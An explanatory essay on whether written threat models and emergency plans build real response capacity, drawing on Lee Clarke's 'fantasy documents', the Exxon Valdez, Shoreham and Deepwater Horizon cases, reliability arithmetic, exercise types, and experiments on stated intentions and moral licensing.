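# Threat models and readiness: does naming a risk build the capacity to respond to it?

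## Threat models, plans and the capacity to respond

Hospitals, health ministries, emergency services and, more recently, companies that build advanced AI systems write documents about catastrophes they have not yet experienced. A threat model is a written account of who or what could cause a particular harm, and by what steps. A response plan sets out who will do what if that harm begins. Emergency managers count both as "preparedness", a term that also covers training, stockpiles, exercises and budgets. It is an empirical question whether organisations with such documents are better able to respond, and whether the documents can substitute for that ability.

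McEntire, Boudrot and colleagues observe in *Planning and Improvisation in Emergency Management* that researchers sometimes treat planning and preparedness as the same thing. Some community leaders do too, and when asked whether they are ready for a disaster, they reply that they have a plan. Before Hurricane Katrina, New Orleans had a very detailed plan for evacuation and shelter but could not carry it out. The sociologist Lee Clarke uses the term "fantasy documents" for plans that lack the means to implement them.

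### One patient, five things

Take a hospital that one evening receives a patient with an infection nobody on the shift has seen before.

A hospital's threat model may describe a traveller who arrives with a fever and a rash, sits for two hours in a full waiting room, and infects a nurse who carries the disease to a ward. Naming that scenario takes perhaps an afternoon. The plan turns it into instructions for the triage nurse to ask about travel, put a mask on the patient, move them to an isolation room and ring the infectious disease doctor on call.

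Capacity is what the hospital needs to carry out those instructions: the room, masks in the right sizes, a doctor on the rota, someone with the authority to close the waiting room, and the money for all of it. Practised skill is separate from capacity, because a nurse who has the right gown may still contaminate herself taking it off if she last did so on a course four years ago. Performance is what the staff actually do that evening, and the hospital can have any of the other four without it.

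European public health researchers make a similar distinction. *A Public Health Preparedness Logic Model* separates capacities from capabilities, the ability to use those capacities, and *Development of a public health emergency preparedness competency model* does the same. But both count written policies and procedures as capacity, along with trained staff and infrastructure. A hospital would then gain capacity by definition each time it finished a plan, which makes it hard to test whether plans help. A more useful definition would include only people, equipment, authority and money.

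*The Problem of Measuring Emergency Preparedness* (2008), by Brian Jackson of the American research organisation RAND, describes a study of 19 local health departments. Researchers asked the departments whether they had a process for receiving and responding to urgent calls at any hour, and 18 said yes. When the researchers tested them, only two of the 19 consistently met the standard. This was a convenience sample, so the result cannot be generalised to all health departments, but it shows how much questionnaire answers can differ from actual performance.

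### Readiness as a probability

Jackson complained that most assessments count inputs, such as plans, supplies and training certificates, because inputs are easy to count. But the public wants to know how likely the response is to work. He proposed measuring "response reliability", which he and his colleagues later defined as the probability that a response system will deliver at least a given level of performance at an actual incident. Similarly, readiness is the probability that an organisation would carry out the needed response in time if the event began now.

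In his simplest example, a city plans to evacuate a small apartment building with one bus, which has a 20% chance of breaking down. The plan is then at most 80% reliable, however many drivers the city trains. With four buses, one breakdown removes a quarter of the capacity. The evacuation takes longer, but everyone may still get out if the hurricane doesn't arrive first.

Jackson, Kay Sullivan Faith and Henry Willis developed the idea in RAND's *Evaluating the Reliability of Emergency Response Systems* (2010), a study for the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). They borrowed an engineering procedure in which analysts map the response, list the ways each part could fail, and estimate how likely each failure is and how much it would weaken the response. A failure can end the response altogether or only reduce its scale.

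In the worked example, 300 responders can each treat about five people in the time available, so the system can treat 1,500 on paper. Its reliability is close to 100% when only a handful of people need help, falls as the number rises, and is zero for 1,501 people, ignoring chance variation in how fast responders work. Two organisations with the same capacity on paper can differ greatly in reliability, because one may stay reliable until near the limit while the other's reliability drops sharply well before it. An assessor who counted only responders and supplies would rate them alike.

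An organisation's readiness therefore depends on the situation. The hospital's readiness for one infectious patient differs from its readiness for fifteen, and may also differ between Sunday night and Tuesday morning.

The definition is exact, but measurements based on it are rough. When Jackson, Faith and Willis tried the method on a real type of emergency, a chlorine gas release, they used 70 after-action reports, which organisations write after an exercise or a real event. The reports contained too little information about how much each problem had mattered, so the researchers could not take the analysis as far as they had with invented numbers. Jackson had already conceded in 2008 that assessors might manage only coarse ratings, such as "high" or "medium".

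### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose ten things have to go right in the hospital. The triage nurse asks about travel and sees that the answer matters. She masks the patient. An isolation room is free. Staff find the protective equipment and put it on correctly. The on-call doctor answers. A sample reaches the right laboratory, someone notifies the public health authority, and someone traces the people who were in the waiting room.

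Let each step work 95% of the time, and let success at one have no bearing on success at another. The chance that all ten work is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

An inspector who checked each step separately would rate them all highly, but the hospital would still fail two times in five. If each step worked 99% of the time, the whole chain would work about 90% of the time. For the whole chain to work 95% of the time, each step would need to work about 99.5% of the time. The chain also can't be more reliable than its weakest step. If the isolation room is free only half the time, the hospital will succeed only half the time even if every other step works perfectly.

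The calculation is harsh in one respect, since it treats every step as indispensable when people can improvise. For example, a nurse who finds the isolation room occupied may put the patient in an empty office and shut the door. Jackson, Faith and Willis also note that human systems adapt in ways that machines do not, so some potential failures never happen.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption. For simplicity, the RAND method treats each failure separately, which, according to a footnote, leaves out cases where many small failures accumulate until the response collapses. Failures also share causes. In the 1,500-patient example, the absence of one key leader disrupts five of the nine functions. Often the shared cause is the emergency itself. Jackson mentions high winds that destroy the antennas dispatchers need, and staff who cannot come in because the disaster has hit their own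 families. In the hospital, the infection may make nurses too sick to work.

Correlated failures can make a ten-step response more likely to succeed on average, though it is easy to assume the opposite. Suppose each step works 98% of the time on nine shifts out of ten, and 70% of the time on the tenth, which is badly short-staffed. The average per step is still about 95%, but all ten steps now succeed about 74% of the time, compared with 60% if failures were independent, because the failures are concentrated on a few bad shifts. On the short-staffed shift, however, all ten steps succeed only about 3% of the time. If an outbreak itself causes the short-staffing, 3% is the figure that matters, and success rates collected on ordinary days won't show it.

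Shared dependencies also make backups less reliable. Two on-call doctors who are each unreachable 5% of the time will both be unreachable 0.25% of the time if their absences are unrelated. If both depend on the same telephone network, and network failures are the usual reason they can't be reached, the figure rises towards 5%.

### What exercises can reveal

An organisation can look for such failures by rehearsing its response. FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions* lists seven types of exercise. Participants talk about a response in discussion-based exercises and carry out at least part of it in operations-based ones.

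| Exercise | What participants do | What the hospital could learn | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seminar or workshop | Hear about a plan, or draft one together | Gaps in the draft | Everything about execution |
| Tabletop | Talk through a scenario with a facilitator | That two departments each expect the other to ring the laboratory | Whether the call gets through, and how long it takes |
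| Game | Make decisions under set rules, often in teams | Which decisions matter most | Whether staff could carry the decisions out |
| Drill | Carry out one function | Whether nurses can put on protective equipment correctly | Failures at the joins between functions |
| Functional | Managers direct a response in real time, usually with imaginary movements of staff and equipment | Whether the command team copes with the pace | Whether people and equipment really are where the managers believe |
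| Full-scale | Several organisations do the work in real time | How the parts fit together | What staff do when they have had no warning |

Tabletop exercises are the easiest scenario exercises to hold and the easiest to read too much into. FEMA's exercise manual, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), advises organisers to remind participants that they are deciding in a "no-fault environment". That encourages the frank talk the format is meant to produce, but it also makes the exercise an undemanding test.

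Jackson and McKay (2011), in *Preparedness Exercises 2.0*, warn against drawing conclusions about failures that an exercise gave no chance to occur. A tabletop exercise, for example, can't show whether vehicles would break down. A scripted failure also gives no evidence of how often that failure would happen. If the facilitator announces that the telephones are dead, observers learn how well people adapt and how much the loss hinders them, but not how reliable the telephones are.

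*The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) reports that operations-based exercises have found errors that discussion and normal practice missed. They also cost more and are held less often. National standards in England require hospitals to hold a communication exercise every six months and a tabletop exercise every year, but a major live exercise only every three years, so a nurse who changes jobs every two years could miss the live exercises entirely.

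Jackson notes that moving 50 people in one bus does not show that an organisation can evacuate a city. Jackson and McKay also describe a single exercise as essentially one observation. A hospital with a readiness of 60% has a 60% chance of passing a perfectly realistic test. To show with 95% confidence that its readiness is above 90%, a hospital would need to pass 29 independent tests in a row. No hospital will hold 29 full-scale exercises, which is one attraction of cheaper tests such as mystery patient drills, where an actor walks in with suspicious symptoms and the staff do not know it is a test.

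### Three hypotheses, and what a zero correlation means

Naming a risk might build readiness, as when a hospital writes its scenario, notices that it has no isolation room, and builds one. It might also have no effect, if the document is filed away and everyone does what they would have done anyway. Or it might displace readiness, because producing the document lowers the effort that goes into capacity. This is called substitution. For example, the infection control team might spend the spring writing instead of fitting masks, or the board might see a finished plan and turn down the request for an isolation room.

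The claim that planning substitutes for the capacity to respond is much stronger than the claim that the two are uncorrelated, and critics of planning can confuse them. Suppose that hospitals with a plan and hospitals without one both handle the unfamiliar infection correctly 60% of the time, so that having a plan is uncorrelated with performing well. Planning could have helped, harmed or made no difference, and the observed figures would be the same. The hospitals that wrote plans might be near airports, see harder cases, and have managed only 50% without plans, in which case planning added ten points. Or they might be rich teaching hospitals that would have managed 70% without plans, in which case planning lowered their rate by ten points.

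A positive correlation can be just as misleading. If the teaching hospitals scored 65% and other hospitals 60%, the teaching hospitals' plans would look useful even though those hospitals would have scored 70% without them.

Telling these stories apart requires comparing what the hospital did with what it would have done over the same period without writing the document. Nobody can observe the latter directly, but researchers can approximate it by assigning planning at random, or by tracking budgets and staff hours when a new rule requires some organisations to write plans but not similar ones. They have to measure both effort and results, because a plan might take hours from mask-fitting and still leave the hospital readier on balance, if knowing whom to call is worth more than the lost practice.

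Bad measurement could also explain a zero correlation between capacity scores and outcomes. A score that measures capacity badly will correlate weakly with outcomes even where capacity matters a great deal. *Tools for Assessment of Country Preparedness for Public Health Emergencies* reviews 12 assessment tools and sets out what a good one needs, including items that are valid indicators of actual performance in an emergency. Few of the 12 met all of its requirements.

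### What each kind of evidence can show

Serious emergencies are rare and differ from one another. *The European experience with testing and surveillance* points out that preparedness therefore cannot be measured with the kind of statistics used elsewhere in medicine, such as death rates after surgery. Researchers have to use several imperfect substitutes.

Randomised experiments come closest to the missing comparison, because chance decides who makes a plan, but they mostly concern individuals and small tasks. Comparisons of countries' preparedness scores with deaths in a pandemic use an outcome that matters, but the countries also differ in other ways that could affect deaths. Histories of foreseen disasters can show which step of a response failed, though emergencies that went well attract fewer inquiries. Studies of exercises rely heavily on what participants say afterwards; Skryabina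 and colleagues found that perceptions were often the main source of information on whether an exercise had helped in a real incident. Unannounced drills measure performance directly, but only for the steps they cover. For AI developers, the evidence consists of published policies and a short record of incidents, much of it written by the companies concerned.

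## Theories of why plans stand in for capacity, and the case for planning

A plan can take the place of capacity only if somebody accepts the document instead of equipment and trained people, and keeps accepting it for years. Lee Clarke gives the best-known account of how that happens. His critics, and to some extent Clarke himself, argue that planning can leave an organisation better prepared even if nobody ever opens the plan.

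### Clarke's argument

Clarke's *Mission Improbable* (1999) studies organisations that planned for disasters they had never managed. American officials planned to rebuild society after a nuclear war, to evacuate Long Island after a reactor accident, and to recover ten million gallons of oil from the sea.

The argument starts from a lack of experience. A power company that loses lines every winter learns how many repair crews it needs and how long repairs take, but it has no such experience with reactor meltdowns. Regulators, courts and neighbours still ask for a plan, and the company can hardly tell them that nobody knows what would happen.

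So the planners look for a familiar event that the unfamiliar one supposedly resembles, and this resemblance is what Clarke calls the fantasy. In a review of Clarke's book for *Administrative Science Quarterly*, Guillén (2001) explains that power companies based their plans for nuclear accidents on blueprints that had worked in natural disasters. Once planners treat a meltdown as a kind of storm, they can estimate how many buses, hours and staff they need. They can then put a size on a risk they know almost nothing about, and officials can call that risk acceptable.

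By this stage the plan has readers who will never have to use it but want to know that somebody is in charge, and it succeeds if it persuades them. Because the event is so rare, years may pass before anything proves them wrong. Guillén stresses that, in Clarke's account, the documents come out of conflict and bargaining among companies, agencies, courts, consultants and protest groups, not a trick by executives. Brown and Eriksson (2008), in *A plan for (certain) failure*, include the organisation itself among those a plan reassures, so a plan can reassure people without anyone lying.

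Clarke's technical term for a fantasy document is a symbolic plan. An operational plan rests on experience of similar events and staff can use it to direct their work, whereas a symbolic plan promises more than anyone can deliver. A power company may have an operational storm plan that its crews use every winter and a symbolic evacuation plan that nobody has ever carried out. A single document can also be operational for the first hour of an emergency and symbolic for the third day.

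Guillén complains that Clarke wavers on how symbolic plans affect capacity. In some passages the plans have no effect, and organisations carry on exactly as they would have done without them. Towards the end of the book the plans substitute for capacity, because organisations that believe they can cope with a failure become less watchful, learn less and may neglect prevention. Guillén suspects that the second view is right, but wants better support for it.

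### Oil in Prince William Sound

Alyeska, a company owned by seven oil firms, ran the Alaska pipeline and was responsible for the first response to spills near the port of Valdez. In 1987 it added a scenario for a 200,000-barrel tanker spill to its response plan. According to the National Wildlife Federation's *Tragedy in Alaska*, the imaginary spill was 30 miles from Valdez. The scenario proved to be an accurate threat model. Two years later the Exxon Valdez ran aground 25 miles from the port and lost about 260,000 barrels.

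Clarke spent ten days in Alaska that summer interviewing officials. The figures below come from his field report, *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill*.

| | Alyeska's scenario | March 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Good visibility, 5-knot winds | Calm for about two days, then 70 mph winds |
| Floating barriers (booms) | On site within 5 hours | Full emergency crew on site after at least 14 hours; no boom around the ship for another 21 |
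| Chemical dispersant | No separate estimate; 9 to 17 hours for a smaller spill | 4,000 gallons on hand, nearly 500,000 needed |
| Coordination | Flawless communication among all agencies | Confusion over who should decide |
| Oil recovered | 50% at sea, 15% from the shore | Nearly 1,100 miles of shoreline oiled within two weeks |

The barge that should have carried the booms was due for replacement, and workers had unloaded it. Reloading delayed it by ten hours. Some officials thought a faster response could have contained the oil while the sea was calm. Clarke doubted it, since the slick was probably too large for any amount of boom. The response failed even though the weather for those two days was as good as in Alyeska's scenario, which looks absurdly optimistic.

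State regulators had insisted on the large-spill scenario. Alyeska wrote that such a spill was "highly unlikely" and gave it two pages in a 248-page plan, perhaps two-thirds of which was maps and equipment lists. Clarke later wrote in *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, on the University of Chicago Press blog, that the planners had taken assumptions from small spills in sheltered water, where cleanup is possible, and applied them almost unchanged to a big one. The state approved the plan but gained very little from having demanded a worse scenario.

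The case may also include an example of substitution. Alyeska once had a team whose only job was to prepare for and respond to spills, but in the early 1980s it gave the team's members other main duties. Clarke attributes this change to growing confidence that the system was safe. He does not say that the plan caused it, and the 1987 scenario came too late to have done so. Earlier versions of the plan may have contributed to the confidence, but his report gives no way to separate their influence from that of several years without a major accident.

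### An evacuation that never happened

Before the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) could run the nuclear power station it had built at Shoreham at full power, it needed an approved plan for protecting people nearby. State and local governments usually write these plans. As GAO's *Unique Features of Shoreham Nuclear Plant Emergency Planning* (1986) explains, New York State and Suffolk County declined to, so the company wrote one itself. Its employees and contractors would direct traffic and drive buses. In 1985, a licensing board of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) settled many of the planning disputes in LILCO's favour, but ruled that the company had no legal authority to carry out important parts of the plan.

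FEMA evaluated an exercise there in February 1986, after agreeing with the NRC that it would not have to make an overall finding. According to GAO's *Emergency Preparedness*, FEMA believed it could not make one unless the state and county took part or LILCO gained the missing authority.

More than 1,000 people took part in the exercise. They knew the date in advance, but not about two messages that the evaluators had held back. At 10:40 one coordinator received a note saying that a gravel truck and three cars were blocking an evacuation road. A second note, about an overturned fuel truck, followed at around 11:00. Suffolk County alleged that the head of the evacuation did not hear about either until about 12:13, when a FEMA controller mentioned them, and that a crew did not reach the fuel truck until about 14:10.

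The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Initial Decision (Emergency Plan Exercise)* (1988) found that the coordinator had not passed the news to superiors or colleagues, and that many traffic posts had stood empty until well after jams would have formed. An earlier board had judged LILCO's training programme adequate on paper, subject to confirmation in an exercise. The 1988 board found fundamental flaws in the programme and barred a full-power licence until LILCO corrected them.

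LILCO revised the plan and held another exercise in June 1988. Sable (1988), FEMA's regional director, reported that 94 elements of the plan were now adequate and seven inadequate, and recommended a favourable finding. But his staff had assumed that in a real accident the officials who had refused to plan would do their best to protect the public, would follow the company's plan, and would have the resources to do so. The company, the county and the state had been arguing for years about whether they would.

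Clarke wrote about Shoreham with Charles Perrow, a sociologist known for his work on accidents in complex technologies. In a 1996 article they argued that organisations use unrealistic plans to justify increasingly complex systems to themselves and others, and that this helps explain why such systems do not foster learning. Perrow was not a neutral observer, as *Charles Perrow CV* lists his work in 1986 as a consultant and witness for Suffolk County in its campaign against the plant.

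The later record also fits their thesis less well than the 1986 exercise does. LILCO changed its procedures so that road crews would assemble earlier in an accident, leased sites where evacuees could change buses, and signed a new fuel contract. Some of this was real capacity that came out of the planning process. How useful it would have been is unknown, because the plant never operated commercially.

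### BP and the Gulf of Mexico

In April 2010 an explosion destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, and oil from BP's well flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. Federal regulators had approved BP's spill response plan, which listed walruses among the Gulf's sensitive wildlife, although none live there. Members of Congress found that three other oil companies' plans also listed walruses. BP had told regulators that it could skim and remove more than 490,000 barrels a day. Government scientists later estimated that about 4.9 million barrels had escaped and that skimmers had collected about 3% of it over the whole spill, or roughly 150,000 barrels, which is less than a third of what BP had said it could remove in one day.

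While the oil was still flowing, Clarke said he had no definitive details but thought it "highly likely" that the companies had expected shallow-water methods to work just as well in deep water. He also predicted that BP would fail to recover 20% of the oil, his threshold for success, which he wrote that nobody had ever reached on open water. On the government's estimates, he was right about the oil that reached the surface, of which crews skimmed 3% of the total spill and burned another 5%. But BP also captured about 17% directly at the well, mostly with equipment that engineers developed or adapted during the emergency. If that counts, the response passed his threshold, largely through improvisation.

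### Why the checkers accept the paper

Clarke's three cases all involve regulators who read a plan and approved it. John Meyer and Brian Rowan's 1977 article *Institutionalized Organizations* offers a general explanation. Organisations adopt departments, job titles and procedures partly because outsiders expect them to, and these bring legitimacy and money whether or not they help with the work. If the formal structure gets in the way, managers let the work diverge from it. Managers avoid close inspection, and everyone relies on everyone else's good faith. An emergency plan suits this arrangement well, since an organisation can keep one for years without staff changing anything they do.

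Michael Power, a professor of accounting, described the inspectors' side in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors often can't observe the performance they care about, so they check the organisation's own system of controls, looking at whether a procedure exists and whether someone signed it. Power thought the paperwork could either stay separate from the work, as Meyer and Rowan expected, or take it over, with staff spending their time on whatever auditors can check. Only the second outcome reduces an organisation's capacity, and Power's account of it is the clearest explanation in this literature of how substitution happens.

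Shoreham is a small example of how checking against rules differs from checking performance. If a siren failed, LILCO's drivers were to warn residents by loudspeaker. In the 1986 exercise, three drivers took 70, 78 and 90 minutes, and the slowest covered only about half of the assigned area in that time. The county said the limit was 45 minutes, but the board found for the company because it decided that no limit applied to backup warnings. The ruling may well have been legally correct, but residents would still have waited over an hour for a warning.

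Emergency managers have their own reasons to value paperwork. One is that a finished plan gives them an output to show for their budget. Drennan, McConnell and Stark point out in *Risk and Crisis Management* that successful prevention gives them none, because nothing happens. Svensson's *Crisis managers would benefit from a more flexible approach* (2024) describes research by Edward Deverell and Adrian Ganic that identified eleven indicators crisis managers use to judge performance. All eleven concerned rationalisation, control, or following routines and plans. A manager who dropped the plan because it no longer fitted the crisis might score badly on them.

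Disaster researchers call the result the "paper plan syndrome". Erik Auf der Heide, an emergency physician, used the term in his 1989 handbook *Disaster Response* for the illusion of preparedness that comes from completing a written plan. He argued that a plan is worthless without valid assumptions about how people behave, a place for other organisations, resources to carry it out, and users who know and accept it. Alyeska's plan met few of these conditions, and LILCO's lacked the cooperation of the state and county.

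Thomas Birkland extended Clarke's idea to the reports that officials write after a disaster. In *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* (2009), he argues that many of these reports exist to prove that somebody in authority has done something, and that people then generally ignore them. In a later summary, *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?*, he notes that the US government launched the Department of Homeland Security before it set up the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks, so the department can't have been a lesson from that inquiry. He also names a success. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA inspected heat shields much more closely because investigators had told it to.

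*Lessons We Don't Learn* (Donahue and Tuohy, 2006) examines why the same problems recur from one disaster to the next. Recurrence is what one would expect if Birkland is right, but it is weak evidence by itself, because lessons that organisations had learned would stop appearing in the reports. Birkland himself says that it is difficult to test whether learning has taken place.

Exercises can also be ceremonial. *The myth of preparedness*, an essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, describes British counterterrorism exercises in which participants watch a bomb go off on video and work through a timetable of expected actions for the first five minutes, the first fifteen, and so on. The essay interprets the training materials and has no data on how participants performed later. Still, an exercise whose organiser has fixed both the event and the right response would not have revealed what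 the two surprise notes revealed at Shoreham.

### The case for planning

Defenders of planning agree with much of this. E. L. Quarantelli, a sociologist who studied how communities respond to disasters for decades, insisted that planning is a process and that people wrongly equate it with producing a document. Ronald Perry and Michael Lindell's *Preparedness for Emergency Response* (2003) makes the same point, treating the written plan as a snapshot of a process that should never stop, alongside training and exercises.

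The benefit they have in mind can come from writing a single line of a plan. Suppose a hospital's infection control nurse has to write down who will ring the laboratory at night. She finds the number, speaks to the duty officer, and learns that the laboratory has no courier after eight o'clock, so she asks for a courier contract in the next budget. If somebody then loses the plan, the hospital still has the contract, and two people who may have to work together at night have already spoken. An assessor who asks afterwards whether staff consulted the plan would miss these benefits.

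A plan can also let outsiders hold an organisation to specific commitments. Once Alaska approved Alyeska's plan, the plan's provisions had the force of law. This did not improve the response in March 1989, but it meant that Alyeska had broken a specific commitment about booms and response times, and could not claim that nobody had expected it to act. Alaska later passed stricter laws on spill plans.

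Eriksson and McConnell (2011), in *Contingency planning for crisis management*, defend planning by making only modest claims for it. Planners can anticipate only some of the many things that influence a crisis response, so a well-planned response can fail and a badly planned one can succeed. A badly planned response succeeded in Alaska. Alyeska had written that it would protect the salmon hatchery at Sawmill Bay within six hours, even in its smaller scenario, but for several days no major organisation did so. Fishers from Cordova and other villages pooled their money, bought boom from as far away as Japan and Europe, and saved the bay.

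This position is sensible but hard to refute, since almost any outcome is compatible with it. The process defence has a more specific weakness, which is that it applies only to organisations that go through the process. A company that buys its plan from a consultant makes no contacts and discovers no gaps. Even when people do plan together, what they learn leaves with them when they change jobs, and the document looks the same as before.

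Clarke is closer to the defenders of planning than his vocabulary suggests. Guillén notes that Clarke reviews several disasters in which realistic planning reduced the harm. In the Alaska report, Clarke praises parts of the plans and calls for explicit attention to realistic worst cases, and in 2010 he wrote that planning for events that have never happened is "hard but not impossible". He wants organisations to admit what they cannot do. His own evidence shows how difficult it is for outsiders to make them do so, since Alaska's regulators asked for a plan for a large spill and received a two-page scenario that assumed good weather.

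### What each side should expect to see

Scores based mainly on documents will not settle the argument. Clarke would expect such a score to predict little about performance in an unprecedented disaster, and more about performance in frequent emergencies. Defenders of the planning process would also expect a weak correlation, because the score measures the document and not the contacts people make while planning. Their case would be seriously weakened if organisations that had planned together for years did no better than others in equally difficult emergencies, but few preparedness indices record who planned with whom.

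Exercises are somewhat more informative. If a plan is symbolic, its owners should do well in tests they design and badly when someone else adds a surprise. If planning builds capacity, the second exercise should go better than the first. Shoreham fits both predictions. The company failed on surprise messages in 1986 and did much better in 1988, but it had also drafted the 1988 objectives, which FEMA and the NRC then reviewed.

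The two sides differ most over surprise tests. Clarke's theory implies that organisations will perform much worse in unannounced tests than in announced ones, however good the plan is. The process defence implies a smaller drop where current staff did the planning. Only substitution predicts that spending and staff time will fall after a plan is approved, and that results in surprise tests will get worse too. Checking this would require measurements from before and after approval. The study of urgent calls to health departments lacks that comparison, so it cannot show that claiming to be ready caused the gap.

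### Recognising a fantasy document before the disaster

Any plan looks foolish after it has failed. By April 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Lesson to Be Learned From Valdez*, everyone on the scene agreed that the plans had been almost totally inadequate for such a spill. The state had nevertheless approved Alyeska's plan. If "fantasy document" only means a plan that failed, the term can't explain why the plan failed. Clarke's best-known cases may have this problem, because he went to Alaska after the spill. A fairer test would be to rate many plans in advance, including plans for emergencies that later went well, and then compare the ratings with the results.

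Some of the warning signs were visible beforehand, however. Anyone could have found that Alaska had less than 1% of the dispersant a large spill would need, and asked whether a cleanup on that scale had ever worked. Clarke describes the approved approach as a patchwork of guesses from smaller cleanups, most of which had been unsuccessful. Alyeska's planners had assumed lighter winds for the larger spill than for the smaller one. At Shoreham, it was public knowledge that the state and county had not consented, and a biologist could have noticed the walruses in the Gulf spill plan. A reader could run similar checks on a pandemic plan that British officials had rehearsed, or on an AI developer's safety framework.

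A reader can call a plan a fantasy before any disaster if one of its essential steps is nearly impossible. Reading is much less useful for finding steps that people could carry out but will get wrong. LILCO's procedures already required the coordinator at Shoreham to tell colleagues about a blocked road, but no reviewer could have learned from those procedures that the coordinator would fail to pass on a note about a gravel truck.

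## Experiments on whether stating a plan helps people act

Randomised experiments on planning mostly involve individuals. A few suggest that announcing an intention can take the place of acting on it. Many more show that people are somewhat more likely to act if they plan a specific action for a specific moment.

### When somebody notices the intention

Someone who wants to become a lawyer collects signs of being one, such as law books, a placement or a good mark. According to self-completion theory, a stated intention can also serve as a sign once another person has noticed it. The would-be lawyer then feels closer to the goal and has less reason to do the work, so stating the intention would substitute, on a small scale, for acting on it.

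*When Intentions Go Public* (Gollwitzer, Sheeran and colleagues, 2009) tested whether stating a plan helps people act, using 168 students in Germany. In the first experiment, psychology students wrote down two study intentions for the coming week, such as taking their reading more seriously. The experimenter read some students' intentions in front of them, and told the others that the page was in the questionnaire by mistake and would be thrown away. The next two experiments compared noticed and unnoticed intentions in similar ways. In the fourth, some law students read their intentions aloud to a small group, and others rated pictures of landscapes.

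| Students analysed | Measure | Intention noticed | Intention not noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 psychology students | Days in the week on which they said they had acted on an intention | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 30 law students | Minutes spent on practice cases | 41.5 | 45.7 |
| 29 aspiring clinical psychologists | Minutes spent watching a 40-minute therapy video | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| 24 law students | How much they felt like a jurist, marked on a line | 4.2 | 3.1 |

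All four results fit the theory. In the third experiment, the effect appeared only among students strongly committed to clinical psychology, who watched for 28 minutes if the experimenter had noticed their intention and 39 if not. But that subgroup had only about 13 members, and the result for all the aspiring clinical psychologists passed the usual significance threshold only on a one-tailed test, which counts differences in the predicted direction alone. The law students' difference was only four minutes out of 45, although it was very large in standardised terms (d = 1.10, where d is the gap between two averages divided by the spread of scores, and 0.8 counts as large).

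No direct replication seems to have appeared since. In *Does disclosing intention make it less likely that we act on it?*, Glessmer (2025) describes reading through the later research and concludes that there is "no answer (yet)".

Even if the effect is real, it is narrower than people often assume. Every student in these experiments had stated an intention and only the audience varied, so the results can't show that stating an intention is worse than stating none. The intentions were also too vague for anyone to easily tell whether a student had failed. Gollwitzer and colleagues suggested that people might escape the effect by feeling accountable to the audience, by setting standards it could check, or by adding a plan for when to act. A regulator who reads a company's plan and tests it six months later is therefore very different from the audience in these experiments, an experimenter who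 glanced at a page.

### Moral licensing

Another possible route to substitution is moral licensing, in which people who have just done something good feel freer to do something less good. This could lead a hospital board with a finished plan to turn down the isolation room.

In a 2001 experiment by Benoît Monin and Dale Miller, participants chose among five job applicants. For some participants, the outstanding applicant was a Black man or a white woman, so picking the best candidate also gave them evidence that they were not prejudiced. These participants were later more willing to say that a different job would suit a white person or a man. Hundreds of papers on this effect, known as moral licensing, followed. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (2015) put the average effect at d = 0.31. It also found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones, which suggests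 that null results were going unpublished.

Most replications have not supported the theory. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* tested whether writing about one's own good qualities makes people less generous, with samples of 105, 150 and 940, and found no licensing in any of them. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, repeated the job applicant experiment with 932 people. The effect was close to zero for ethnicity. For gender it was reversed, and people who had been able to pick a woman were then less inclined to say that a job suited men.

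In *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024) drew studies at random from the literature, in case these teams had happened to choose weak ones, and repeated them with samples two and a half times as large. Licensing appeared in 73% of the original findings but only 8% of the replications. Another 20% of the replications showed the opposite, that people who had behaved well continued to do so, and 72% showed no clear effect.

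Donnelly and colleagues ran all their replications online, which may matter because online participants usually sit alone. Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, pooled 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and sorted the experiments by whether anyone could see what participants did. After correction for publication bias, licensing was moderately strong when somebody was watching (0.51 on a scale similar to d) and absent when nobody was (−0.01). On this account, licensing comes from having earned a good reputation with others and has little to do with private self-image.

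This makes licensing harder to dismiss altogether, because organisations usually write emergency plans for an audience. But Rotella and colleagues compared separate experiments, and those with observers may differ from the rest in other ways. A large trial that randomly assigned whether participants were observed would be much better evidence. The claim that an audience turns a plan into a substitute for action rests on four small experiments and one comparison across studies.

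### If X happens, I will do Y

Wanting to do something doesn't guarantee doing it. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) cites a meta-analysis of experiments that succeeded in strengthening people's intentions. A medium-to-large change in intention produced only a small-to-medium change in behaviour (d = 0.36).

Peter Gollwitzer, who also led the experiments on noticed intentions, proposed a remedy he called an implementation intention, a plan of the form "if X happens, I will do Y". Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2009) describe a trial in which epilepsy patients completed a sentence stating when, where and during what activity they would take their pill. Over a month, 79% took their medication on schedule, compared with 55% of patients who were just as keen but had no such plan.

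Planning is thought to help in two ways. People notice a cue more readily when they have thought about it in advance. The plan also links the cue to the action in memory, so the action comes to mind without further deliberation. This should help a nurse at the end of a night shift, who may have little attention left.

Gollwitzer and Sheeran's *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006) combined 94 tests and found that making a plan had an average effect of d = 0.65 on goal achievement. *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions* reports that the tests had more than 8,000 participants and that most control groups had already set themselves the goal. The 0.65 therefore mostly measures the effect of adding a plan to an existing goal.

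Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer later analysed 642 tests. Average effects ranged from 0.27 to 0.66 depending on the outcome, and were larger when plans had an if-then form, when people strongly wanted to reach the goal, and when they rehearsed the plan. The average was 0.43 for the 373 comparisons they classed as true if-then plans. Melum and Martiny-Huenger (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans*, object that this group over-represents laboratory studies in which researchers gave participants a ready-made plan, because Sheeran and colleagues had to know what a plan was to classify it.

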